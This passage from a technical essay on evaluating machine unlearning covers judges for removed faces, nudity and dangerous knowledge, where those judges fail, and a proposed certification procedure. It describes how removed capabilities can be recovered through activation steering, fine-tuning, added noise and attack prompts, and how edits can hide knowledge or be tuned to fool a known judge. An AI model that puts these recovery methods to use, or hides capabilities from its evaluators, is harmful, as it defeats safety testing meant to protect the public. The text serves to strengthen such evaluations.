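The team tested this method on five commercial services, including Amazon Rekognition and Face++. One set of names covered 80 celebrities, ten in each of eight groups, and the other covered 2,755 athletes from the Tokyo Olympics. To check the method, one of the researchers labelled the faces by hand, which took 200 hours. The automatic estimates of accuracy closely matched those from the hand labels. They also showed differences between groups, in particular lower accuracy for Asian women.

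The method's weakness is that the correct answers depend partly on the recognizers being tested. If most of them fail to recognize a person in the same difficult picture, the vote labels it as someone else, and their shared error isn't counted. The hand labels suggest that this was rare in ordinary web photographs, but it could be more common in a group that all the recognizers recognize poorly.

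The team also kept only pictures in which every service found exactly one face, about 58,600 of the 223,000 athlete pictures. This excluded any picture in which a service had failed to detect the face. If detection fails more often for some groups, as it did for Asian women and Black men in *FairDeFace*, the test will understate the difference between groups.

For a removal test, a developer could use the method to compare recognizers on real photographs of people from the same demographic groups as the people to be removed. It would not work on the edited model's outputs, because after a successful edit the largest block of similar faces may well show the substitute, whom the method would then label as the right person.

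## Testing removed knowledge in language models

When a developer tries to remove knowledge from a language model, the recognizer has to judge what the model writes. The knowledge may be a private fact (such as somebody's address), technical information that could help someone build a weapon, or the contents of a book. A private fact usually has one correct answer to look for. Dangerous knowledge is harder to check because many different answers could help an attacker. For a book, the developer must first decide whether to remove its wording, its plot or its author's style.

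Two benchmarks are common in this research. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, so they know exactly where its knowledge came from, and then try to remove what it learned about some of the authors. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, including biology and cybersecurity, that models learn about in ordinary training.

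### Word overlap

ROUGE-L is a simple judge that compares the model's answer with a reference answer. It finds the longest series of words that occurs in both, in the same order. The recall version divides the length of that series by the length of the reference.

Suppose the removed fact is "Her father worked as a baker in Lisbon". The answer "He made bread for a living in the Portuguese capital" states the same fact in other words, but it scores only 0.25 because it contains two of the eight reference words. "Her father worked as a tailor in Madrid" gets the job and the city wrong, yet it contains six of them and scores 0.75.

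A model can score fairly high on TOFU without having been trained on it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.44 and 0.37 for two such models. (This Xiang is not the one who led VisualErase.) An edited model that scores far lower, such as 0.05, is therefore probably refusing to answer or writing nonsense.

### Multiple choice

WMDP questions have four options. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the usual reading of the results, in which 25% is the chance level and lower accuracy means more successful forgetting. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so:

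k = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model without the knowledge still picks the right option a quarter of the time. The Rogan–Gladen formula can correct for this by treating the test as a judge with 100% sensitivity and 75% specificity. An accuracy of 37% then suggests that the model still knows 16% of the answers, since (37% − 25%) / 75% = 16%.

That estimate is too high if some of the questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that raters checked 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions and found 20 that tested knowledge they did not consider dangerous. The original model scored 58% and the edited model scored 37%. If the edited model answered every harmless question correctly and guessed at random on the rest, it would score 37% with no dangerous knowledge left. If it answered only 58% of the harmless questions correctly,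 it could still answer about 11% of the dangerous questions without guessing.

The model may also have learned the knowledge from sources other than the texts the developer removed. *SHRED* (2026) looked for a long keyword from each correct answer in the texts WMDP supplies for removal. It found one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model could lose everything it learned from those texts and still answer correctly. The developer would then have succeeded in removing the texts' influence but failed to make the model safe.

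A model that refuses to answer can appear to have lost knowledge it still has. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option to the WMDP biology questions, "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model picked it 12.4% of the time. After an edit with NPO, a method that makes the removed answers less probable, the model picked it 94.2% of the time. After RMU, which disrupts the model's internal signals on the removed topic, the figure was 62.5%. *Leak@k* treats the NPO result as evidence of effective removal, but a model that had learned to avoid the subject would also pick the fifth option, even if it still knew the answer.

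Multiple choice has an advantage when the edit has damaged the model's writing, because the software usually compares the probabilities of the options and the model need not write a coherent sentence. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) tested a method called GradDiff that left a model repeating single words. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell only from 59.6% to 57.5%, although its written answers would have suggested that it had forgotten far more.

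### Trained classifiers

A classifier for natural language inference estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Xiang and colleagues use one to compare each answer with the reference:

score = ½ × [I(answer → reference) + I(reference → answer)] × (1 − C) × (1 − N)

I is the probability that the first sentence implies the second. C is the probability that the answer contradicts the reference, and N is the probability that the answer is neutral toward the reference. A paraphrase scores high because each sentence implies the other.

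An incomplete answer can score close to zero even if it reveals most of the fact. Suppose the reference is "She was born in Porto on 8 September 1956" and the model answers "She was born in Porto in 1956". The reference implies the answer, but the answer does not imply the reference because it omits the day and month. If the classifier gives the two implications probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, with C at 0.01 and N at 0.94, the score is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.06, or about 0.03. The model still gives her birthplace, so the removal has failed for anyone who wanted that removed.

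The classifier can also count a lucky guess as knowledge. TOFU includes questions such as whether an author's books are available in other languages. A model with no knowledge of the author can answer "yes" and match the reference. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for specific dates, names and places from little-known historical events.

### Language models as judges

In many recent papers, another language model scores the edited model's answer, given the question, a reference answer and scoring instructions. This judge can recognize a paraphrase, and a detailed rubric lets it distinguish cases that a single score would mix up. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) asks for one score for how natural the answer is and another for how far its meaning is from the removed fact. If the judge gave only the second score, garbled text would look like ideal forgetting.

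These judges can still miss knowledge the model has. A judge that checks for the reference answer may fail to flag a different answer that is just as dangerous, and no judge can detect knowledge the model withholds. Like a classifier, these judges can also count a guess as knowledge.

Three studies compare such judges with people. Xiang and colleagues had people check 50 TOFU samples in each language, mostly native speakers. The three judges agreed with them as follows:

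| Judge | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| Inference classifier | 88.3% | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 94% | 94% |

GPT-5 clearly beats word overlap here. Its lead over the classifier is less certain, since each answer changes the score by two percentage points. The samples may also include answers from unedited models, which are probably easier to judge.

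Singh and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 360 answers from edited models. Six people saw each answer with the judge's verdict and decided whether the verdict was correct. All six agreed with one another in 96.7% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. The team reports that the judge also matched the human verdicts closely. Showing people the judge's verdict probably raised the agreement, because people tend to follow automated decisions.

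*MLUBench* (2026) compares how GPT-4o and two doctoral students scored the outputs of an edited model that answers questions about images. The students used the same instructions as GPT-4o and settled their disagreements by discussion. Over ten groups of questions, GPT-4o's average score was 0.136 and the students' was 0.137. Scores for individual groups differed more, such as 0.380 against 0.450 and 0.070 against 0.010. These differences cancelled out in the average, so the close averages would not help someone who cares about only one group.

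Averages can also make a poor judge look as good as a better one. *SEPS* (2025) found correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between overall scores from ROUGE and from a language-model judge. ROUGE agrees poorly with people on single answers, but its overall scores can still track those of a better judge because, as with the face recognizers, a judge can rank very different methods correctly and still miscount the failures of each.

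### Shared errors among language-model judges

Some papers test a language-model judge against other language models instead of people. *REDaCT* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o chose the same one of four labels for 94% of 100 answers from edited models. *GRACE*, a language-model method unrelated to the image method of that name, used three judges. They agreed strongly on five of six qualities but only moderately on the sixth, "deviation quality", where Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.)

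As with face recognizers, agreement between judges is reassuring only if they would make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 language-inference items, scoring their answers against the majority view of 100 people per item. The task is close to a removal judge's, since both involve deciding whether one text implies another. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. By the same formula that corrects for correlated outputs, the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8φ), or 2.18, independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 1/φ, about 2.6. The same calculation gave 5.79 for human annotators.

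The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly more than the best single model's 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. Deciding whether an answer contains a particular name should be easier, but easier questions may not remove the overlap between judges. On a reasoning task where the panel reached 88.7%, its nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.48 independent votes.

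Language models also tend to make the same errors in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three leading models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

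*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they are more accurate or come from the same developer. Replacing old judges with more accurate ones could therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch with a second model. If all the judges miss the same kind of partial leak, they will all wrongly report that the tested model has forgotten the knowledge.

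### Questions that stay too close to the removed text

A judge can only assess answers to the questions the model was asked. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 paraphrases, both alone and after three unrelated examples, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every answer was wrong. Testing this way raised measured accuracy on the removed facts by 31% for the original model and by up to 43% for edited ones.

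The stricter rule also increases the effect of the judge's false alarms. If each answer had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, 26% of fully forgotten facts would look remembered after 30 answers per question. JensUn, the team's own method, trains the model to answer "No idea". It scored 0% on 100 facts, so the judge flagged none of roughly 3,000 answers. Plausible wrong guesses would be a harder test of the judge than "No idea".

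A change of language can matter more than a paraphrase. Xiang and colleagues taught a model the TOFU authors in five languages and then removed two authors at a time. The table gives average classifier scores out of 100 on the removed facts:

| Language of the question | Before removal | After removal in English | After removal in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 7 | 1 |
| Chinese | 100 | 92 | 1 |
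| German | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Russian | 97 | 78 | 0 |
| Turkish | 92 | 43 | 1 |

An English test would suggest that the removal had nearly succeeded, while a Chinese speaker could still get almost everything.

Jia, Li and colleagues argue in *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) that tests also need text that does not resemble the removed material but that the model could have learned to predict from it. A developer who removes a novel for copyright reasons, for example, may expect the model to get worse at fan fiction based on it. The team generated such sentences automatically and kept those that training on the removed text made more probable but that lay far from that text in the model's internal representation.

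The team made 18 edited models by combining three language models, two removal methods and three targets: a fantasy novel, toxic comments and dangerous biology. It then applied seven common measures to the removed text and to the generated sentences. Most of these measures use the probability that the model gives to a sentence, and none uses the model's answers to questions. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the average scores for the two sets of text differed by more than half a standard deviation.

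In the published results, the generated sentences looked less forgotten in 68 of those 77 cases and more forgotten in the other nine. Of the 68, 38 came from the 42 comparisons on the novel, 15 from the toxic comments and 15 from the dangerous biology. The evidence that ordinary tests overstate removal is therefore strong for the novel but much weaker for the dangerous biology, the target that matters most for safety.

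It is also debatable whether an edited model should do badly on the generated sentences. The team required them to be fairly probable under the original model, and many of them might also be probable under a model that had never been trained on the novel. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the removal methods may be at fault, but argue that a good measure should detect the failure either way.

Image generators have a similar weakness. In the EMMA benchmark, Wei and colleagues use prompts that describe a target without naming it, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They had people confirm that these prompts suggest the intended targets. Most of the five removal methods, including MACE, did noticeably worse on such descriptions than on names.

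Some test prompts describe part of what the model was supposed to forget. EMMA's prompt for the Converse logo mentions black canvas high-tops and a star in a circle. A model that had never seen the brand might draw something similar from those words alone. A tester would need to know what such a model draws to tell whether the model being tested has retained the logo or is only following the prompt.

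### Knowledge that remains inside the model

Xiang and colleagues compared their models' internal signals before and after removal. Most of the change was in the later layers, which produce the answer, and little was in the early and middle layers, which process the meaning of the question. The team restored about half of the lost knowledge in one model and 90% in another by adjusting these signals while the model ran, without showing it the removed facts. Random adjustments restored much less. The team chose settings that worked well on the removed facts, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to what an outsider would typically achieve. Even so, much of the knowledge had survived a removal that looked nearly complete from the outside.

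*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (AISTATS 2026) reports that, in models that sort inputs into classes, many removal methods mainly break the link between the model's internal features and its final layer. The features still separate the removed class from the others, and a simple classifier trained on them recovers almost the original accuracy.

This result should also be compared with one from a model trained without the class. A network trained without zebra images may still have features for stripes and horses, which a simple classifier could use to recognize zebras. The test is convincing only if the classifier does better with the edited model's features than with those of the model trained without the class.

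Researchers have begun to test measures of unlearning on models whose knowledge they control. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses 30 models trained with the target knowledge and 30 trained without it, and checks how well a measure separates the two groups. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies this kind of check to 20 measures. Its own measure, which copies internal signals from one model into another to test whether they still carry the answer, separated the groups best, with an AUC of 0.971.

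But the two groups contain ordinary models, so a measure that detects openly available knowledge may still miss knowledge that an edit has hidden. Similarly, a face recognizer can do well on the original model's portraits and badly on half-removed faces.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, propose a test called FADE that compares the edited model with a reference model that never saw the unwanted data. It takes outputs generated by both models and compares the probabilities each model assigns to them, rather than looking for particular answers. This applies the strict standard for unlearning directly. The team tested language models on TOFU and image generators on the UnlearnCanvas benchmark. Methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures failed this test, and many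 left the model further from the reference than it had been before the edit.

A large FADE distance shows that the edit failed to recreate the model that would have existed without the data, but it does not prove that the knowledge remains. A model that never saw TOFU will often invent an answer about an author, while an edited one may refuse or produce nonsense. FADE would count that as a difference even if the edited model had forgotten everything. Someone who wants a dangerous capability gone may not mind such a difference, as long as the model is still useful.

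A small distance from a retrained model can also be misleading. Wichert and Sikdar (2024) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning* that researchers often choose the data to forget at random. Removing a few random examples hardly changes a model, so one that has forgotten nothing may closely resemble one retrained without them. Wichert and Sikdar recommend testing with examples that strongly influence the model.

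FADE's main limitation is that it needs a reference model trained without the data to be forgotten. Researchers can easily train one for TOFU because the authors it covers are fictional and the model learns about them in a separate step. For dangerous biology in a large commercial model, retraining without the data is as impractical as it is for image generators.

### Later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means further training on new material, can bring removed knowledge back even if the new material does not contain it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned edited models on data unrelated to the removed historical facts. The table shows the share of facts that each model gave correctly for at least one version of the question, compared with 76% for the original model:

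| Removal method | Right after the edit | After unrelated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2% | 51% |
| KL-Div | 1% | 40% |
| RMU | 12% | 14% |
| JensUn | 0% | 3% |

Right after the edit, KL-Div looks much better than RMU, but after fine-tuning on unrelated data, RMU does far better. That data could not have taught the models these facts, so GradDiff and KL-Div must have left most of them in place. JensUn did well in this test, but its score rose to 23% when the new data covered related events. A longer edit kept the score at 3%.

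*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in image generators. Users often fine-tune open models to draw a particular person, pet or style. This training could weaken or partly reverse the removal, even when the new subject was unrelated to the removed one. Some internal components drifted back toward their state in the original model. The paper also presents a removal method that leaves these components unchanged and reportedly resists recovery better.

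### What a perfect recognizer would settle

A perfect recognizer would detect the target in every output that contained it and in no others. This would remove the errors of word-overlap scoring and the mistakes that judges on a panel share. It would show exactly how often the target appeared, but only for the questions asked, the languages used, and the version of the model tested.

For the model that Xiang and colleagues edited in English, an accurate recognizer would still report almost no knowledge in English and nearly all of it in Chinese. For KL-Div, it would report about 1% before fine-tuning and 40% afterward. All four measurements would be correct, but a developer who published only the first of each pair would badly mislead readers about what the model had lost.

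A company that keeps the model on its own servers can deal with much of this by testing more phrasings and languages and repeating the tests after each update. Once it releases the weights, it can't test every future version. Before release, it can look inside the model and fine-tune it to check whether the removal has failed, but passing these tests only means that those particular attempts did not find or restore the knowledge.

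## Choosing and combining evaluators

To certify that a capability has been removed, a developer needs several judges that fail in different ways, and people to check a sample of the outputs in which those judges detect no sign of the capability. Researchers already do parts of this, but the full procedure below is a proposal based on evidence about how recognizers fail.

### Existing guidance

The most detailed official guidance is *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises outside organizations that test language models to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or scoring rubrics, measuring how well they agree, and applying prediction-powered inference. Evaluators comparing models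 should use the same graders and criteria for all outputs.

This advice also applies to removal tests, but the document doesn't cover safeguard testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, or the interpretation of results. A removal claim depends on both. The document also covers only language models, so it doesn't address face recognizers or nudity detectors.

NIST has similar guidance in draft, AI 800-2, and asked for comments on it until March 31, 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. NIST (2026) took comments on another evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, until October 6. NIST also has a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation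 Program to Benchmark Performance*.

The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes how to measure a judge's reliability while answering the question the evaluation was designed for. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides the statistical method, a family of Bayesian regression models that estimate how a judge's bias varies with the type of response and other factors. A removal test could use such a regression to estimate whether a recognizer is more lenient than people specifically on the edited model's outputs. It is unclear whether any AI company has published comparable rules for validating the judges it uses to test its own removals.

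When the target is rare, a representative sample can contain too few examples of it to measure how many a judge misses. If 2% of outputs show the target and people label a random 100, they will find it in about two. A judge that never flagged anything would still agree with them on about 98 of the 100. That judge's Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0.

A judge's kappa can be much lower than its simple agreement rate. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language-model judges with about 541,000 judgments. On one of its three benchmarks, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its simple agreement rate. A removal paper that reports only "95% agreement with people" could therefore have a nearly useless judge.

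*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how publishers try to get cited by AI search tools, has a checklist for language-model judges that comes closest to what a removal test needs. It recommends using a judge from a different model family than the generator and not telling the judge which version it is scoring. It also recommends having people check a stratified sample, drawn separately from each kind of output, and reporting sensitivity, specificity, patterns of disagreement and at least one measure that needs no judge.

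### The procedure

The table separates what people already do, or what guidance already recommends, from what the procedure adds.

| Step | Existing practice or guidance | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the threat | The International Network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring | Name who might recognize the target and the highest acceptable rate |
| 2. Choose judges that differ | Some removal papers add a second recognizer | Choose judges by training data, method and role in the removal |
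| 3. Keep one judge unseen | NIST tests models on data hidden from developers | Hide a judge as well |
| 4. Fix the rules in advance | The International Network calls advance plans best practice | Include thresholds, the combining rule and outputs without a face |
| 5. Measure the judges' errors | The EMMA team checked object classifiers on edited models | Do this for every kind of target |
| 6. Have people review a sample | Guidance recommends human validation | Sample the unflagged outputs separately |
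| 7. Report by group | NIST does this for face recognition | Do it for removal |
| 8. Add a test that does not rely on outputs | Researchers examine models' internal signals | Require it when the claim is about ability |

The claim "The model has forgotten this person" has to be made specific enough to test, for example as "People who know this person will recognize them in fewer than 1% of images from these 25 prompts." Whether people or face-search software should make the final judgment depends on the threat. The 1% limit is a value judgment, and the person who asked for the removal may want a lower one than the developer does.

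Similar face recognizers tend to miss the same likenesses, so adding a weaker judge of a different kind can help more than adding a strong one of the same kind. In the earlier example, recognizers A and B each caught 60% of likenesses but only 70% together. A judge that caught only 50% of likenesses, including half of those A missed, would catch 80% together with A.

A developer should not rely on a recognizer to certify an edit if they also used it to train the edit, or even just to pick the best of several settings. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) surveys 112 methods of hiding identity in pictures, some of which use a trained face recognizer during their own training. According to the survey, ArcFace is the most common recognizer in this research.

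For language models, the judge should come from a different family than the edited model. If one model writes the test questions, answers them and grades the answers, a gap in its knowledge can affect all three.

An outside tester should choose the unseen judge and run it once, after the developer has finished the edit. If the developer sees the score and then adjusts the edit, the judge is no longer unseen, and the next attempt needs a new one. There are only a few good public face recognizers, so a determined developer could try them all beforehand. The tester can make this harder by training a private recognizer or keeping the prompts and reference photographs secret.

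Evaluation rules, such as a detector's threshold, need to be fixed before the developer sees the results. Kil and colleagues set the threshold for NudeNet, a nudity detector, at 0.8 because lower settings raised too many false alarms, while other removal papers have used thresholds between 0.45 and 0.70. Each choice may be reasonable, but a developer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the threshold that makes the edit look best.

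Testers will still need some outputs for adjusting prompts and thresholds. The International Network suggests splitting the test items into three separate sets. Testers explore with two to five items, tune on 70% to 80% of the total, and report results only on the remaining 20% to 30%. These shares are rules of thumb, and a removal test that needs a precise final estimate should put more items in the last set.

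The plan also has to cover human judgments. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question the usual method of merging several human ratings of each item into a single answer treated as correct when the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating. For example, if the plan does not specify whether a blurred nude counts, raters will decide for themselves, and the merged answer will hide that they were answering different questions.

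**Errors on the edited model's outputs.** *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for stress-testing language-model judges, found no set-up that was reliable across all its tests. Small changes in formatting or wording affected the verdicts, so error rates measured with one version of the instructions may be wrong for another.

Kil and colleagues' check of Qwen3-VL illustrates why sensitivity and false alarms need separate figures. People labelled 34 of the 328 images as full violations, and Qwen3-VL detected 32 of them. But it gave that label to 85 images in all, so 53 of its detections were false alarms by the human standard. Its labels put the rate of full violations at 26%, compared with 10% from the human labels.

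Qwen3-VL would therefore be a poor judge for a final count but a promising one for finding images that people should review. Its performance on an edited model is unknown, because the images came from an unprotected model and from two methods that steer generation without changing the model's weights. Its sensitivity is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 99%, because there were only 34 violations.

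An overall sample gives little information about each group. If 140 reviewed outputs are split equally among eight groups, each group has about 17, and finding no likeness in 17 outputs is still consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. To claim that an edit works for every group, a developer needs a separate sample from each one.

Kil and colleagues' method, EBSG, shows why certification needs a test that does not rely on outputs. EBSG leaves the image generator's weights unchanged and steers each image away from unwanted content during generation. On the Ring-A-Bell attack prompts, it reduced full violations from 50.6% of outputs to 2.5%. The team then tried to bring the nudity back by adding noise during generation. They made 24 attempts for each of 79 prompts and kept the image that NudeNet rated most unsafe for each prompt. Qwen3-VL labeled only one of these 79 images a full violation.

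The model can still draw nudity as well as before, even though these scores suggest that the ability is almost gone, because nobody changed its weights. Anyone who can switch EBSG off gets the original model back. Kil and colleagues say clearly that they measured suppression, not permanent removal. Editing the weights can also hide knowledge without removing it. If the developer plans to release the weights, the certificate should also require examining the model's internal signals and, where possible, comparing them with those of a model that never learned the target.

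### Any, majority or all

A tester who uses several judges needs a rule for combining their verdicts. An output can count as showing the target if any judge flags it, if a majority do, or only if all do.

If two judges each have a sensitivity of 60% and their misses are independent, the "any" rule catches 84% of the likenesses and the "all" rule catches 36%. If they miss exactly the same likenesses, both rules catch 60%, the same as one judge alone. Real pairs of judges usually fall between these two cases.

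The "any" rule also collects the false alarms of every judge. Suppose there are three judges, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and all their errors are independent. They look at 1,000 outputs, of which 50 show the target. The expected results, rounded to whole outputs, are:

| Rule | Likenesses caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Recognition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
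| One judge alone | 30 | 19 | 4.9% |
| Any judge flags | 47 | 56 | 10.3% |
| Majority flag | 32 | 1 | 3.4% |
| All flag | 11 | 0 | 1.1% |

The true presence rate is 5%. Using one judge gives the closest estimate, but only because its 19 false alarms nearly cancel its 20 misses. "Any" finds nearly all the likenesses but gives twice the true rate, because more than half of its detections are wrong. "All" makes the removal look almost five times as good as it is.

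Majority voting removes nearly all the false alarms, but it catches hardly more likenesses than one judge does, and fewer if the judges are weak. If each judge catches only 40% of the likenesses, as could happen with half-removed faces, a majority of three catches 35%. When only one judge can still recognize the person, the others outvote it, even though a future user may have that same judge.

For certification, the best use of "any" is therefore to pick outputs for people to check. In the example, they would check 103 outputs, discard the 56 false alarms and keep the 47 likenesses. They would still miss the three likenesses that no judge flagged, so they should also check a sample of the unflagged outputs.

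The rule should be the opposite for people the edit was supposed to leave alone. If recognition by any one judge is enough, a damaged portrait can count as preserved, which makes the result look better. Requiring all the judges to recognize the person is more cautious.

Wei and colleagues use a fourth rule in their de-identification study, averaging the similarity scores of three recognizers and comparing the average with one threshold. This makes the result less dependent on a recognizer that an alteration was designed to fool. But averaging can miss a match. If the three similarities are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, the average is 0.167, just below the team's loosest threshold of 0.172, so the face counts as hidden even though 0.40 is above every threshold the team set for a single recognizer.

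For TIP-IM at the loosest threshold, the average matched 14.4% of faces, compared with 7.0% for ArcFace and 24.1% for AdaFace. The study does not report results for the other rules, but the ArcFace and AdaFace rates limit what they could be. Counting a match by either recognizer would give between 24.1% and 31.1%, and requiring both to match would give at most 7.0%.

### A worked sampling example

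In an invented example, an edited model generates 1,000 images for prompts that name a removed person. Judge A flags 20 images and judge B flags 50. Both flag 10 of the same images, so together they flag 60 different ones. People review all 60 and a random 140 of the other 940, without knowing which images the judges flagged.

| Flagged by | Images | Reviewed | Target confirmed | Estimated total |
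|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A | 10 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Only B | 40 | 40 | 28 | 28 |
| Neither | 940 | 140 | 7 | 47 |
| All images | 1,000 | 200 | 52 | 92 |

People confirm the target in 45 of the 60 flagged images. They also find it in 7 of the 140 unflagged images they check, or 5%, which implies about 47 of all 940 unflagged images. The estimated total is 45 + 47 = 92 of 1,000 images, or 9.2%. A paper that relied on judge A alone would have reported 2%.

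The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the unflagged images. Seven out of 140 is compatible with a true share of about 2.4% to 10.0%, or 23 to 94 of the 940 unflagged images. Adding the 45 confirmed images gives a 95% interval of 6.8% to 13.9% for these 1,000 images. The interval would be somewhat wider for the model's future outputs, and wider still for other people removed by the same method.

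People reviewed every flagged image but only about one in seven of the others, so each likeness they found among the unflagged images has to count as 6.7. Dividing the 52 confirmed images by the 200 reviewed ones, which gives 26%, would therefore be wrong.

The table also gives rough sensitivities for the judges. Judge A caught 17 of an estimated 92 likenesses (18%), and judge B caught 38 (41%). Together they caught 45 (49%), leaving about half that neither caught.

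People have to look at the 140 unflagged images to find the likenesses that both judges missed. The tester could instead estimate the total from how much the judges overlap, as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many turn up both times. Here the formula gives 17 × 38 / 10, or about 65 likenesses, well below 92. It assumes that the judges' misses are independent, so the estimate is too low if both judges tend to miss the same difficult faces.

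The judges save only a modest amount of human work. If people had reviewed 200 random images instead, the standard error would have been about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.7 here. Better judges would help more, because they would leave fewer likenesses among the unflagged images. Reviewing the flagged images also produces 45 confirmed failures, which the developer can study to find out what the edit left behind.

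Raters' mistakes can greatly affect the unflagged part. If raters see the removed person in 2% of pictures of strangers, about three of the seven likenesses in the sample could be mistakes. Scaled up, these mistakes would account for about 19 of the estimated 92. Mixing in pictures of lookalikes would show how often raters make this mistake.

Images in which the detector finds no face should form their own group, and people should review a separate random sample from it. They can see immediately whether an image is blank, shows someone from behind or contains a likeness that the detector missed. These images then don't have to be either dropped or all counted as successful removals.

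### What each kind of disagreement means

The judges and the human reviewers can disagree in several ways, with different consequences for the certificate:

| Result | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Judges flag little, and people find little among the unflagged outputs | The target is rare in these outputs | Certify the claim for the tested prompts |
| One judge flags more, and people confirm its detections | The other judge misses likenesses | Use the human-checked estimate |
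| One judge flags more, and people reject its detections | That judge raises false alarms | Count the confirmed cases and publish the raw rate too |
| Judges flag little, but people find the target among the unflagged outputs | The judges share misses | Use the human-checked estimate and look for a different kind of judge |
| Recognizers match a face that people take for somebody else | They respond to different features | Count it as a failure if the threat is face search |
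| The unseen judge flags more than the known ones | The edit may exploit the known judges' weaknesses | Withhold the certificate until people have checked the extra detections |
| Judges disagree mainly about a few people | The edit or a judge fails for those people | Give results for each person instead of an average |
| Outputs are clean, but an internal test finds the target | The edit suppresses the target without removing it | Certify only what ordinary users of a hosted model will see |

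In most of these cases, the scores alone do not show which judge is right. If judge A reports 2% and judge B reports 5%, B may be finding likenesses that A misses, or it may be raising false alarms. In the sampling example, people confirmed 38 of B's 50 detections, so B was mostly right. With Qwen3-VL, people rejected most of the detections. A developer who averages the two scores has no reason to think the result, 3.5%, is closer to the truth.

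### When to withhold a certificate

The tester should compare the upper end of the interval with the limit in the claim. With an interval from 6.8% to 13.9%, the edit meets a limit of 15% and fails a limit of 5%. For a limit of 10%, the result is inconclusive, and the tester should review more images before deciding. The tester should report "inconclusive" as a separate result because small studies have wide intervals, and a developer could otherwise present the failure to find a problem as proof that there is none.

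Establishing a strict upper limit takes a lot of human review, even when reviewers find no likenesses. If they confirm none of the 60 flagged images, they would still have to review about 300 of the 940 unflagged ones, and find no likeness in any of them, to put the upper limit for all 1,000 images below 1%.

Some results should block a certificate even if the estimated rate is low. If the judges no longer recognize the people the edit should have kept, the model may simply have stopped drawing recognizable faces. If the raters often mistake lookalikes for the removed person, or miss clear likenesses placed in the sample as a check, their verdicts are too unreliable to support a certificate. A claim that the model has lost the ability also fails if an internal test, or brief further training on unrelated material, brings the target back.

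The tester may still be able to certify a narrower claim. For example, EBSG could support the claim that users of a company's own service rarely get explicit images by using the tested attacks, but not a claim about a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Objections

**Cost.** Human review is much more expensive than automated scoring. RAND found that its best automated grader of open-ended answers did as well as a small pilot group of nonexperts, at a cost several orders of magnitude lower. But its automated graders' average errors ranged from 9 to 25 percentage points. Errors that large may be acceptable when scoring long answers, but they are far too large for deciding whether a presence rate is 2% or 9%.

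The sampling example needs 200 reviewed images. With three raters per image and 30 seconds per judgment, the review takes five hours of rater time, which is easily manageable for a company when someone asks it to remove their face. For a research paper with 50 removed people, the same precision on each person would take 250 hours. Researchers could reasonably review one sample across all 50 instead, if they report only an average across those people.

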